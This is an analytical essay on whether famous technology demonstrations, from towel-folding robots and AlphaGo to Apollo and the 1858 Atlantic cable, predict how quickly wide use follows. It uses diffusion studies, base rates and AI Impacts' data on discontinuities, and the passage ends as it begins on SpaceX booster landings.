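# Do landmark technology demonstrations predict how fast deployment follows?

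## What counts as a landmark demonstration, and what counts as deployment?

A technology demonstration is a public showing that a machine or a method can do something. Engineers, investors and governments have often taken famous demonstrations, such as the Apollo Moon landings and the program AlphaGo's victory over a Go champion in 2016, as signs that practical use was near. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) must decide whether to make the same inference whenever a system does something for the first time and someone asks when hospitals, factories or households will use it. Practical use sometimes follows within months, sometimes after decades, and sometimes never. Testing whether demonstrations help predict the timing requires clear definitions of "demonstration" and "deployment", because people use both words loosely.

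In July 2026, surgeons operating humanoid robots removed gallbladders from live pigs by keyhole surgery, which Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, reported as the first success of its kind. The article raised the prospect of surgeons operating remotely, perhaps even on patients in space. A forecaster who wants to say when such robots will come into use must first decide which event to predict. It could be the first human patient, the first hospital that uses the robots every week, or the year in which they do a tenth of all gallbladder operations, and these events may be decades apart.

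### Four kinds of demonstration

Some demonstrations prove that a task is possible but leave open how fast it can be done and at what cost. In 2010 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and the computer scientist Pieter Abbeel, got a robot to pick towels out of a heap, find two adjacent corners with its cameras, and fold and stack them. The robot had never encountered these towels before, and it succeeded in all 50 trials, according to *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (2010). Earlier robots could fold a towel that started in a known position. The Berkeley team solved the step before that, getting a crumpled towel into a known shape.

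Other demonstrations set a record. Twelve years after the Berkeley towels, *SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) presented a two-armed system that folded 30 to 40 garments an hour with a 93% success rate, up from three to six an hour for earlier robots. Michigan Public (2022), a US radio broadcaster, called this record speed "for robots, that is", and mentioned a dry cleaner's estimate that an average load takes about 20 minutes to fold. The comparison with human speed matters for a forecast because buyers care how a robot compares with a worker, which a record over earlier machines doesn't measure.

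A contest pits a machine against a rival under fixed rules. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and the public setting and strong opponent made the result hard to dispute. But the fixed rules excluded the disorder of practical work. Hardly anyone needs a machine that wins at Go, so any large practical benefit had to come from applying its method to other problems.

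In a full-scale trial, people run the technology under close to working conditions. In 2026, the French startup Gobano Robotics ran a towel-folding robot in an industrial laundry for an 18-hour shift. According to *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026), the company reported a 99.5% success rate at 68% of a human worker's throughput. These figures are useful to a laundry manager, but they cover one shift rather than a year's operation, and the company chose the day and the towels, which were all white.

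### The 1978 definition

*The Role of Demonstrations in Federal R&D Policy* (1978) defines a demonstration strictly, as a project that operates an innovation "at or near full scale in a realistic environment" in order to formulate national policy, promote the innovation's use, or both. Glennan, Hederman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation wrote the study for the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory office of the US Congress.

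The double purpose reflects two meanings of "demonstrate" that the RAND researchers found in use, which were testing whether an innovation works and persuading others to adopt one that the demonstrators already believe in. Federal experiments with guaranteed incomes, which tested whether recipients would work less, were meant to inform policy, while solar heating demonstrations were meant to promote the technology. For promotional projects, success meant diffusion, with others taking up the innovation away from the original site. The definition excluded large engineering tests of components, such as running an aircraft engine in a test cell, because these involve neither a whole system nor a realistic setting. Five years later GAO (1983), the auditing office of Congress, used almost the same wording in a review of demonstrations at the US housing department.

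Of the four examples above, only the laundry shift comes near this standard. The Berkeley robot and SpeedFolding both worked in laboratories. A definition that excluded them would also exclude most of the events that make people expect a technology soon. *Landmark demonstration* therefore has a broader meaning here. It is a publicly reported first success at a task, which people at the time widely took as a sign of practical use to come.

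The stricter definition is still a useful standard for comparison. According to the Office of Technology Assessment study, potential adopters need to know what an innovation costs to adopt and run, how reliable it is in use, whether demand exists, and whether it can work at their own site. A proof of possibility provides almost none of this information. The *performance gap* is the difference between what a demonstration achieved and what regular use requires in cost, speed, scale or reliability.

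A full-scale demonstration can still mislead potential buyers. At a desalination plant in Freeport, Texas, engineers were still developing the process while the demonstration ran. Their work improved performance but repeatedly interrupted the plant's operation, and potential buyers wrongly concluded that the process was unreliable. As of 1978, nobody had adopted it. The RAND researchers described the technology in such cases as not "well in hand", meaning that its main technical problems were unsolved when the demonstration began.

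### Two milestones, and how the choice changes the answer

Deployment has two milestones, first service and wide use. *First service* is the first regular use by people or organisations that did not take part in the demonstration. The Gobano shift does not qualify, because it was a single run reported by the maker itself. *Wide use* begins when use reaches about a tenth of the market that people at the time said the demonstration would open. The one-tenth threshold is a convention. It is beyond the enthusiasts and well short of saturation, and a different threshold would shift the dates somewhat. Using the market people described at the time matters more, because it stops anyone from later defining the market more narrowly to make the technology look widely adopted. The *lag* is the number of years from the demonstration to one of these milestones, and it means very little unless the milestone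 is named.

Towel folding shows how much depends on what counts as deployment. The 2010 Berkeley announcement began with robots that make beds and do laundry. Eric Berger of Willow Garage, which built the robot, said in TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Achieve Breakthrough With Towel-Folding Robot* that personal robots would be the next "paradigm-shifting personal productivity tool". The expected use was in homes, so households are the market to watch.

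First service came in commercial laundries instead. *Where autonomy works*, a review of robot capabilities by the research organisation Epoch AI, credits DYNA Robotics, a Californian company, with the strongest evidence of sustained folding. Its robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the work passed quality checks. The German technology news site heise online reports that the company's robots operate regularly in hotels and laundries for up to 16 hours a day. The lag from 2010 to first service was at most about sixteen years.

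Households do not yet widely use laundry-folding robots. DeGeurin reports that humanoid robots that attempt laundry are on sale to early adopters for several thousand dollars. One home robot does its chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it remotely. The lag to wide household use is therefore more than sixteen years, but only this minimum is known, which statisticians call a *censored case*. A forecaster asked in 2010 whether robots would fold people's laundry by 2026 could have been right with either a yes or a no, depending on the milestone.

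How broadly a task is defined also affects whether it counts as deployed. Epoch AI grades tasks on a five-step scale: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. It grades laundry folding as validated in the lab, even though DYNA has paying clients, because its definition of the task includes T-shirts, trousers and sheets. If the task were only folding towels, the same evidence would support a higher grade. Anyone measuring the lag should therefore write down the task definition before looking up what happened.

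Measuring the time to deployment also requires deciding whether the task or the method must reach service. DYNA's robots do the same task as Berkeley's 2010 robot, but by a different method. They run on the company's own foundation model, a large neural network that learns from broad data before engineers adapt it to a job, while Berkeley's system relied on a purpose-made method for spotting corners. For a practical task, doing it in service by any method counts as deployment. For a board game, the demonstrated method itself must reach service, so deployment depends on *transfer*, the use of a demonstrated method on a task other than the one demonstrated. Epoch AI uses "transfer" more loosely, for new objects and new rooms as well as new tasks, and found that robot demonstrations rarely show it even in that sense.

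Forecasts of AI as a whole have the same ambiguity. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, organisations build it into widely used products, and society measurably changes. An expert who expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level) by 2030 and one who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour 2116. The 69 years between these dates are not all expected lag, because answers to such surveys also change with the wording, by ten to fifteen years according to Sarma and colleagues, even when the definition stays the same.

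### What it means to predict

A forecaster can make an estimate without studying the demonstration. They first choose a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a starting estimate, and then look up the *base rate*, which is how often, or how soon, the outcome occurred within that class. The AI safety textbook of CeSIA, a French research centre, describes a simple version that uses the average of three to five similar historical examples as the baseline. Epoch AI's survey of AI timeline models contrasts this "outside view" with an "inside view" that draws on details such as computing power and algorithmic progress.

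A demonstration predicts deployment only if knowing about it improves on a forecast made from the base rate alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 comparable technologies reach first service within ten years. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Forecasting 30% for every technology gives an average score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Now suppose that half of the technologies had a landmark demonstration, and that 20 of those 50 reached service, compared with 10 of the other 50. A forecaster who knows this can forecast 40% for the first group and 20% for the second, for an average score of (0.24 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.20. The technologies with a demonstration were twice as likely to reach service, but knowing this improved the score by only about a twentieth,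 so a demonstration can be real evidence and still leave most of the uncertainty.

The example depends on the 50 technologies without a demonstration. A collection of only landmark demonstrations can show how long use took to follow and which features went with short lags, but not that demonstrated technologies do better than the rest. That requires broader studies of how technologies spread.

Choosing the reference class is the weak point of the method, because every case belongs to many classes. The pig operations could count as medical AI or as robots handling soft, slippery objects. For medical AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that diagnostic systems with human-level accuracy in research often need another three to five years before widespread deployment. For robots handling soft objects, the towel example suggests a much longer delay. The same report says that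 AI coding assistants were widely adopted within one to four years of release, but they share little with a surgical robot except the label "AI". Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* lists classes that people have used to estimate when general AI will arrive, including some as different as "ambitious STEM technology" and "notable mathematical conjectures". No formula picks the right class. Trying several and looking at the spread at least acknowledges the uncertainty, and CeSIA's textbook expressly allows examples from different classes.

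The mean lag is also misleading when some technologies have not yet reached service. If three technologies took 2, 4 and 6 years and a fourth has still not reached service after 16, the mean is 4 years without the fourth and at least 7 with it, with no upper limit. The median of all four is 5 years however long the fourth takes, so the median is the safer summary as long as more than half of the cases have reached service.

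### Choosing cases fairly

To keep the set of cases fair, we should choose them based on what people could know at the time. The demonstration must have been prominent when it happened, as shown by reports from those weeks. Someone must also have made a public claim about practical use, as Berger did for personal robots. Without such a claim, there is no expectation to test and no market in which to measure a 10% share.

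The features of each case have to be ones that were visible on the day of the demonstration. Torrone told readers in *Towel folding robot* that the video of the Berkeley robot ran at 50 times normal speed. Viewers could infer from this that the robot was very slow, so slowness counts as a feature. A year later, in the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011), Abbeel said that the robot could need five minutes to identify a single corner. His account confirms that the robot was slow, but it doesn't count because a forecaster in 2010 did not have it.

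The sample has to include failures and censored cases, in which deployment hasn't happened yet. Even an abandoned project gives only a minimum lag between demonstration and deployment, because others can revive a technology after its backers give up. Knowable Magazine's *Why robots can't fold laundry*, which cites a 2025 review, gives good reasons why the task is difficult, including that fabric changes its dimensions with every movement of the gripper. But DYNA's robots were folding towels for paying clients at about the same time, so it would have been a mistake to classify the whole task as a failure based on the article's title.

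These rules guard against two errors. *Survivorship bias* arises when only the successes remain available for study. Someone who starts with technologies in daily use and traces each back to its first demonstration will always find a finite lag, because the sample excludes technologies that never came into use. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as foreseeable after learning it. The speed of the 2010 video looks like the obvious clue now, but the 50 successes in 50 trials were just as visible at the time and suggested the opposite outcome.

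RAND's researchers partly avoided this problem in the 1970s by drawing their cases from projects funded by the US government. The case studies by Baer, Conover and colleagues (1976), in *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects*, include nuclear reactors, but also a hydraulic knee prosthesis, a scheme to burn refuse as fuel and a programme for industrialised housing. Few people remember most of these, so the final report under the same title, by Baer, Johnson and Merrow (1976), rests on a less famous sample than most arguments about AI do.

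The usual examples in those arguments, such as Apollo, fusion records, robot races and AlphaGo, were chosen because they are famous today. Both success and disappointment can keep a demonstration famous, so choosing examples this way doesn't necessarily make deployment look faster than it was. Part of the interest in Apollo, for instance, is that so little seemed to follow. The ordinary cases are missing, such as a demonstration that was in the news for a week and led to a modest product eight years later, or to none. Old newspapers can show whether a famous case was already prominent in its own time, but they are much less help in finding forgotten ones. The share of successes among famous demonstrations is therefore a poor estimate of the share among all demonstrations.

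## How long do technologies usually take to come into wide use?

Economists and energy researchers have measured how long many technologies took to spread, without asking whether a famous demonstration came first. In their samples, successful technologies commonly took two to four decades to go from invention to wide use. These figures are the base rates for judging a demonstration, but they depend heavily on how the researchers defined the start and end of that period, and they mostly leave out technologies that failed.

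### From invention to wide use

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) measured how long 13 technologies took to reach "widespread commercialisation". The median was 32 years. They generally counted from the first laboratory test of a prototype until the number in use (or the installed capacity, for power generation) first reached 20% of its peak. They wanted to know how soon new low-carbon technologies could reduce emissions, and they included consumer goods such as televisions for comparison. The table gives their dates, mostly for a country that adopted the technology early.

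| Technology and market | Invention | Market introduction | 20% of peak use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Cash machines and cards, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LED lights, UK | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | over 24 |
| Lithium-ion batteries, world | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Video recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
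| Compact fluorescent bulbs, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas power, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |

The four ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years to come into wide use, compared with 27 for the nine consumer and end-use products. Gross and colleagues did not establish why. Possible reasons are that power stations last for decades, so their owners replace them slowly, and that engineers need time to scale up the units. Products that replaced an existing one, such as LCD televisions, took a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 for those that needed a new market. This difference is tentative because each group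 had only four or five products, and two of the four new-market products took less than 30 years.

The median time from invention to market was 18 years, and the median from market to widespread use was also 18. For gas power, the second period includes 15 years when European rules restricted it. A landmark demonstration usually falls between invention and market. If the technology succeeds, these medians suggest that wide use is still about 18 to 32 years away, depending on how close the technology was to market when it was demonstrated.

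The 20% threshold is measured against the technology's own peak, which nobody knows in advance. French nuclear power passed it in 1980, when capacity reached a fifth of its later maximum, regardless of nuclear's share of French electricity. Even a technology that ended up in a small niche would pass, because it would reach a fifth of its own small peak. Measuring wide use against the market people expected at the time is a harder test for a technology that disappointed.

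The threshold can also make a successful technology look slow to spread. Most people would say that cars were in wide use in the United States before 1954, but the 53 million household vehicles Americans had that year were only a fifth of the 2014 peak of 258 million. The result surprised Gross and colleagues, who attributed it mainly to the growth of population and incomes over the century.

The study deliberately excluded failed technologies, so its sample has survivorship bias. The 32-year median covers only successful technologies and can't be used to estimate the chance that a new one will succeed. The sample of 13 also includes one technology, LED lighting, that had not yet come into wide use. LEDs made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016, but the median counts them as having reached the threshold in 24 years. Treating LEDs as unfinished (censored) puts the median somewhere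 between 32 and 39 years.

### The slow years after a product goes on sale

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measured a shorter period. They studied the formative phase, when a technology is on the market but its designs, suppliers and rules are still unsettled. They counted from the year makers began selling a continuing series of the product to the year 2.5% of potential users had adopted it. For 16 energy technologies, this phase lasted 22 years on average, with a median of 20. It ranged from 4 years for catalytic cracking, an oil refining process, to 85 for stationary steam engines. Without steam engines, the mean would be about 18 years.

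A technology already on sale typically needed about two decades to reach one in forty potential users, so forecasters who treat the first paying customers as a sign of imminent wide use will often predict it too early.

The choice of starting point affects the estimates even more. Inventors built wind turbines and electric bicycles in the 1890s, but continuing commercial production began almost a century later, in Denmark and China. Bento and Wilson's main estimate for wind power is 15 years, counted from the start of that production. Their longest estimate is 115 years, counted from the first working example to the latest plausible end point. Across all 16 technologies, the longest estimates average 75 years. Many landmark demonstrations are more like the first working example than the start of regular sales, so the 22-year average is too short for them.

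Technologies that could readily replace an existing one had shorter formative phases because they could use infrastructure already in place, such as airports, electricity grids or filling stations. Bento and Wilson grouped the technologies by judgement, but the pattern agrees with the shorter times that Gross and colleagues found for replacement products. Steam engines lacked this advantage. Nelles, Salihu and colleagues note in *Lessons from the History of Technology Diffusion and Adoption* that steam became relevant to industry only after engineers had developed a wider variety of machines for it to drive. Unit size, which ranged from a light bulb to a power station, showed no overall relation to the length of the formative phase.

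### Have the lags become shorter?

The longest records come from economists who compare countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when each of 166 countries adopted 15 technologies, including steamships, telephones and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft gave an average of 47 years and a median of 35.

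Comin and Hobijn inferred these dates from the shape of each country's usage curve. Use grows fast just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. For steam and motor ships, the method gives 1813 for the United States (25 years after the first American steamboat patent), 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. They discarded about a third of the estimates as implausible or imprecise. The average includes many countries that started late, so it reflects when a technology spread around the world, which can be long after it found its first customers.

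In the draft, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country fell by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented. The rate of decline was almost the same before and after 1950, so the trend began long before computers. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, with some data up to 2023. They found that the lag averaged 41 years and fell by about two-thirds for each century later a technology was invented.

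Part of this fall is an artefact of how the lags are measured. Fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks began in 2009, so data that end in 2023 cannot show a lag of more than 14 years for them, while a nineteenth-century invention can show a lag of more than a century. Fink and colleagues also date mobile network generations from their commercial launch, but solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 and electric cars from a prototype. The average lags of 2 years for 4G and 56 for solar power therefore measure different things. Their summary says the lag fell from 50 years for technologies that began before 1950 to 15 for those that began after 2000, but the only two on their list from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with averages of 7 and 2 years.

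Comparing technologies of the same age is fairer. Fink and colleagues date mobile phones, personal computers and electric cars all to 1973. The average lag was 14 years for phones and computers, and 37 years for electric cars. In both cross-country studies, differences between technologies explained about twice as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries did. These findings are a reason to choose a reference class by kind of technology, and to be wary of a general rule that everything now spreads faster.

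Energy technologies show little sign of a general speed-up. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the UN agency WIPO, found that clean energy technologies typically took decades to reach even 1% of their market. Nuclear power in France took 20 years, solar power more than 50, and direct reduced iron (made without a blast furnace) 60. Genetically modified crops still take an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval. Software that runs on networks and devices people already have is the clearest exception. Generative AI, for example, had users in almost every country within days of its release.

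Adopting a technology sooner does not guarantee wide use. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt a technology, but falling further behind in how intensively they use it. Fink and colleagues found the same for older technologies, but the gap in use has begun to close for mobile networks.

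### Does a sudden leap predict faster progress?

None of these studies compares technologies that had a spectacular success with those that did not. The closest work is by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop. It looked for sudden leaps in 38 historical trends, such as building height and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress but took only five, so the machine is 95 years early. The researchers counted anything more than ten years early as a discontinuity, and 20 of the 38 trends they examined had at least one.

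Grace (2020) reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the pace of progress had changed abruptly in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, a discontinuity accompanied at least one of the changes. If the relationship is real, Grace wrote, a discontinuity means a "much heightened chance of further fast progress". This is the best evidence that a discontinuity predicts faster progress afterward, but Grace called it a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it, and noted that the team had not measured it carefully. The team had also picked trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so the sample is not typical of technology in general.

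A forecaster sees a discontinuity first and needs to know whether faster growth will follow. The counts published by AI Impacts allow a rough answer. Of the 20 trends with discontinuities, 14 had a change in growth that coincided with one, while at most one of the 18 other trends had a change in growth. But the 20 trends contained 88 discontinuities, and AI Impacts did not report how many of them led to faster growth. The share that did could be far below 14 in 20. Some of the association also comes from the method, because when growth speeds up sharply, the next record tends to lie above the old trend and so counts as a discontinuity.

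Progress on a measure is also different from use. Discontinuities were most common in single features of products, such as the size of ships, with 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The researchers found none in the only three measures of overall value that took cost into account, although these were also the hardest to assess. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but they were not clearly cheaper explosives.

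Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, kept improving after a leap in the 1980s. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had risen by about 0.41 degrees a year since 1911, and physicists took the leading theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the following year, 140 years ahead of the trend, and by 1988 the record was about 125. AI Impacts puts the new rate of progress at 5.7 degrees a year, about fourteen times the old one. These records don't show how quickly the new materials came into wide use, because they don't measure how many cables or magnets were made from them.

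Nothing similar followed the steamship Great Eastern. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it in the 1850s to carry passengers to the Far East, and it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts estimates that it was around 400 years ahead of the trend, using British warships as a stand-in for all ships. Warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, however, and if that acceleration is part of the trend, the lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years. There was never enough traffic to the Far East to fill the ship, so its owners ran it across the Atlantic, where it could not compete on speed, and they lost money for years. Engineers had shown that they could build at that size, but shipowners had little reason to want another, and on many measures shipbuilders took about forty years to produce anything larger.

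The Great Eastern was eventually used to lay telegraph cables, which also had a troubled history. Before 1858, a message between New York and London took more than a week by ship. In August of that year, a cable carried the first telegraph messages across the Atlantic, and people celebrated in the streets. For short messages, this was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend. But a 98-word message took 16 hours to send, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable's insulation deteriorated, and it failed after about a month.

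The public lost confidence, and the project's leader, the American businessman Cyrus Field, could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. The next year the ship Great Eastern laid more than 1,000 miles of cable before the cable snapped and its end sank. Field formed a new company, and in 1866, eight years after the first demonstration, the ship completed a cable that stayed in service. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support, so the failure of the 1858 cable may have delayed the project more than the remaining engineering did.

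## What followed the Apollo Moon landings?

A shortage of money delayed the Atlantic telegraph after its first cable failed, and it ended travel to the Moon even though Apollo had reached its goal. The American astronauts Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969 and returned to Earth four days later with their crewmate Michael Collins. Apollo 11 proved that people could reach the Moon, walk on it and return safely, but not that they could do this cheaply or often.

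The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at about 4.4% in 1966. Annual funding for Apollo rose tenfold in the program's first few years, to roughly $42 billion in today's money (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). At the peak, 420,000 people worked for NASA or its contractors.

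### The plans of 1969

In February 1969 President Richard Nixon set up a Space Task Group under Vice President Spiro Agnew to advise on what should come after Apollo. According to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, the agency's planners wanted a 12-person space station in Earth orbit by 1975, a base on the Moon by 1976 and a reusable space shuttle by 1977. They also wanted to start preparing for a human mission to Mars as early as the 1980s.

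The Space Task Group's report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), came out two months after the first Moon landing. It set out several programmes at different levels of spending. NASA's budget was then about $4 billion a year.

| Programme | NASA's annual budget | First people sent to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Option I | $8–10 billion by 1980 | mid-1980s |
| Option II | peak of nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s | 1986 |
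| Option III | peak of $5.7 billion in 1976 | no date |
| Lower bound | gradual fall to $2–3 billion | none, and no human spaceflight after Apollo and its follow-on missions |

NASA thought a Mars mission could leave as early as 1981 if the country committed to it. The group also thought a station in lunar orbit, and then a base on the surface, could follow, starting in the second half of the 1970s. Agnew and NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, both recommended Option II.

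The group drew these conclusions directly from the demonstration. It wrote that NASA had the competence and technology to land people on Mars within 15 years "by virtue of the Apollo success and other achievements". This was a judgement of what NASA could achieve technically with enough funding, and the group did not estimate how likely that funding was. Its formal recommendation was more cautious. It proposed a Mars mission before the end of the century as a long-range goal and left the pace to the president.

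Even the engineering forecast went well beyond what Apollo had shown. Apollo 11 lasted eight days, while the group expected a Mars flight to take 500 to 600 days. The group listed what NASA would need first, including medical studies of such long flights and much more reliable life support, power and propulsion. Nobody funded the programme, so we don't know whether the 1980s dates were achievable.

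### What happened instead

Nixon chose none of the options because he thought they were too grandiose and expensive. NASA cancelled Apollo 20 in January 1970 because it needed the rocket to launch the Skylab space station, and budget cuts forced it to cancel two more missions that September. Astronauts landed on the Moon six times, and nobody has landed there since December 1972.

The shuttle was the only part of the 1969 plans that Nixon approved. It first flew in 1981, four years later than NASA had proposed. President Ronald Reagan approved a space station in 1984. That project became the International Space Station, whose first piece reached orbit in 1998, 23 years after NASA's original date for a station.

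In April 2026, NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, sent four astronauts around the Moon without landing. They were the first people to fly near the Moon since 1972. NASA had announced in February that the mission after this one, Artemis II, would be Artemis III, which would test landing systems in Earth orbit, and that Artemis IV would attempt a landing in 2028. As of October, Artemis III was on track for the middle of 2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that NASA had not yet chosen between landers from two private companies, SpaceX and Blue Origin.

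The 2028 date could easily slip. NASA's safety advisers planned to recommend that the agency re-examine the Artemis IV mission, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). Robotic missions are also behind schedule. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, found that none of the four landers due to fly for NASA in 2026 had launched by late October. Companies had flown four landers under the same programme in earlier years, but only one had fully succeeded.

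Dinner (2026) reported in *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* that NASA now aims to build a Moon base by 2032. That is 56 years after 1976, the date its planners proposed in 1969. Apollo is still a censored case because it has reached neither of the two milestones used for every case here, first service and wide use. The five later landings don't count as first service because NASA made them itself, and no other organisation has landed people on the Moon. Both lags are therefore more than 57 years.

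### Why the landings stopped

Apollo had a political goal, and the first landing achieved it. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviet Union to the Moon, and wanted a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". Eight years later the Space Task Group wrote that the United States had won the race for the short term, and that public frustration over Soviet achievements, an important reason for supporting Apollo in 1961, had gone. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA requested no further money for Apollo because "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished".

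No other customer was waiting to take over from the government. The 1969 report describes communications, weather and navigation satellites that were already in regular service, doing jobs that people on Earth wanted done. A trip to the Moon, by contrast, brought back rocks, scientific data and prestige, and the group admitted that it could not put a dollar value on benefits such as national self-esteem. RAND's researchers later found that demonstrations with tight deadlines and mostly federal money, as Apollo had, tended not to lead to wider use.

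Each flight also used up the Saturn V rocket and all of the spacecraft on top of it except the small crew capsule. NASA spent $6.6 billion, or about $80 billion in 2025 dollars, developing and building 15 Saturn Vs. That is more than $5 billion per rocket in 2025 dollars. NASA had stopped production in 1968, the year before the first landing, so continuing after the 15th rocket would have meant restarting the production line or designing a new rocket.

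The landing did not lower the cost of the next trip. Each later mission cost far less than the first because most of the development money had already been spent, but the government still cancelled three of them. Flying less often did not reduce spending in proportion. The Space Task Group explained that NASA would have to keep its factories, test sites, control rooms and skilled teams at almost any rate of flight, so a slower programme would cost more per mission. It concluded that the only way to cut the budget deeply was to stop human spaceflight.

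Forecasters could have seen much of this in July 1969. NASA's budget had peaked three years earlier. By the time the group reported, the workforce had fallen from 420,000 to about 190,000, and the group itself called space travel on throwaway rockets costly. The budget and the closed production line both pointed to contraction, although someone who looked only at what Apollo 11 had achieved would have expected rapid expansion.

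Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator in 2026, explains the long gap differently. In a speech on 23 October 2026, he blamed institutional inertia, misplaced priorities and decades of decisions, some of which others had imposed on NASA (Cowing, 2026). This may help explain why the return has taken so long, but it is a poor explanation for the end of Apollo, since NASA was still flying to the Moon successfully when the money ran out. Foust reports that Isaacman has also said his freedom to speed up the Moon programme depends on competition with China, which fits the view that Apollo was funded because of rivalry.

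Both money and the loss of the skills and equipment of the 1960s help explain the present pace. The United States has had to develop and test new landers. NASA has about 14,000 civil servants, down from nearly 35,000 in 1964 and fewer than at any time since before Kennedy's 1961 speech. Dreier estimates that Artemis will have cost roughly $105 billion in 2025 dollars by a landing in 2028, about a third of what Apollo had cost by its first landing.

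### Did Apollo's technology spread anyway?

Defenders of Apollo reply that Moon travel is the wrong thing to measure, because the components and methods that engineers developed for the programme spread widely even though the trips stopped.

Integrated circuits, or chips, are the usual example. In the early 1960s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology decided to build Apollo's guidance computer from chips, which were then new and expensive and had few buyers. The programme became one of the largest early customers, and its orders gave manufacturers a reason to expand production and improve reliability. The average price of a chip fell from about $50 in 1962 to less than $3 in 1968.

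The case partly supports the reply, since Apollo probably helped chips reach other users sooner. But inventors had made the first chips before Kennedy announced the Moon programme, and the US Air Force was also buying them in large numbers for its Minuteman II missiles, so chips would have had an important early market without Apollo. It is hard to say how many years Apollo saved.

Apollo helped the chip industry by buying chips years before anyone landed on the Moon, and by July 1969 chips were already an established product. So even if every claim about Apollo's contribution to chips were true, a forecaster could have learned little from the landing about how fast chips would spread, and much more from their falling price.

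The Nixon administration tried to spread Apollo's methods, with poor results. In 1971 Nixon said he wanted the technology that had taken Americans to the Moon to serve goals on Earth. Teich's *Federal Support of Applied Research* describes the programme that followed, New Technological Opportunities. Its staff collected proposals from federal agencies and companies for projects such as high-speed ground transport in the north-eastern United States, nuclear power for merchant ships and a campaign against kidney disease. The administration decided not to seek money for any of them because they were expensive and their feasibility was unproven. Instead, it set up two small experimental programmes to study how government policy affects innovation in private companies.

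Teich attributes the failure of this and similar presidential programmes more to changing politics than to technology. But the proposals were also very different from a Moon landing. Apollo had shown that a large, well-funded organisation could solve a precisely defined engineering problem by a deadline. Kidney disease is not that kind of problem, and a new railway has to attract passengers as well as work technically.

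### A landing that did lead to regular use

A rocket landing in December 2015 led to regular use much faster than the Moon landings did. SpaceX launched 11 satellites for the communications company Orbcomm on a Falcon 9, and the rocket's first stage, the booster that lifts it off the ground, flew back and landed upright in Florida. Until then, companies had thrown away the booster on every orbital launch of this kind.

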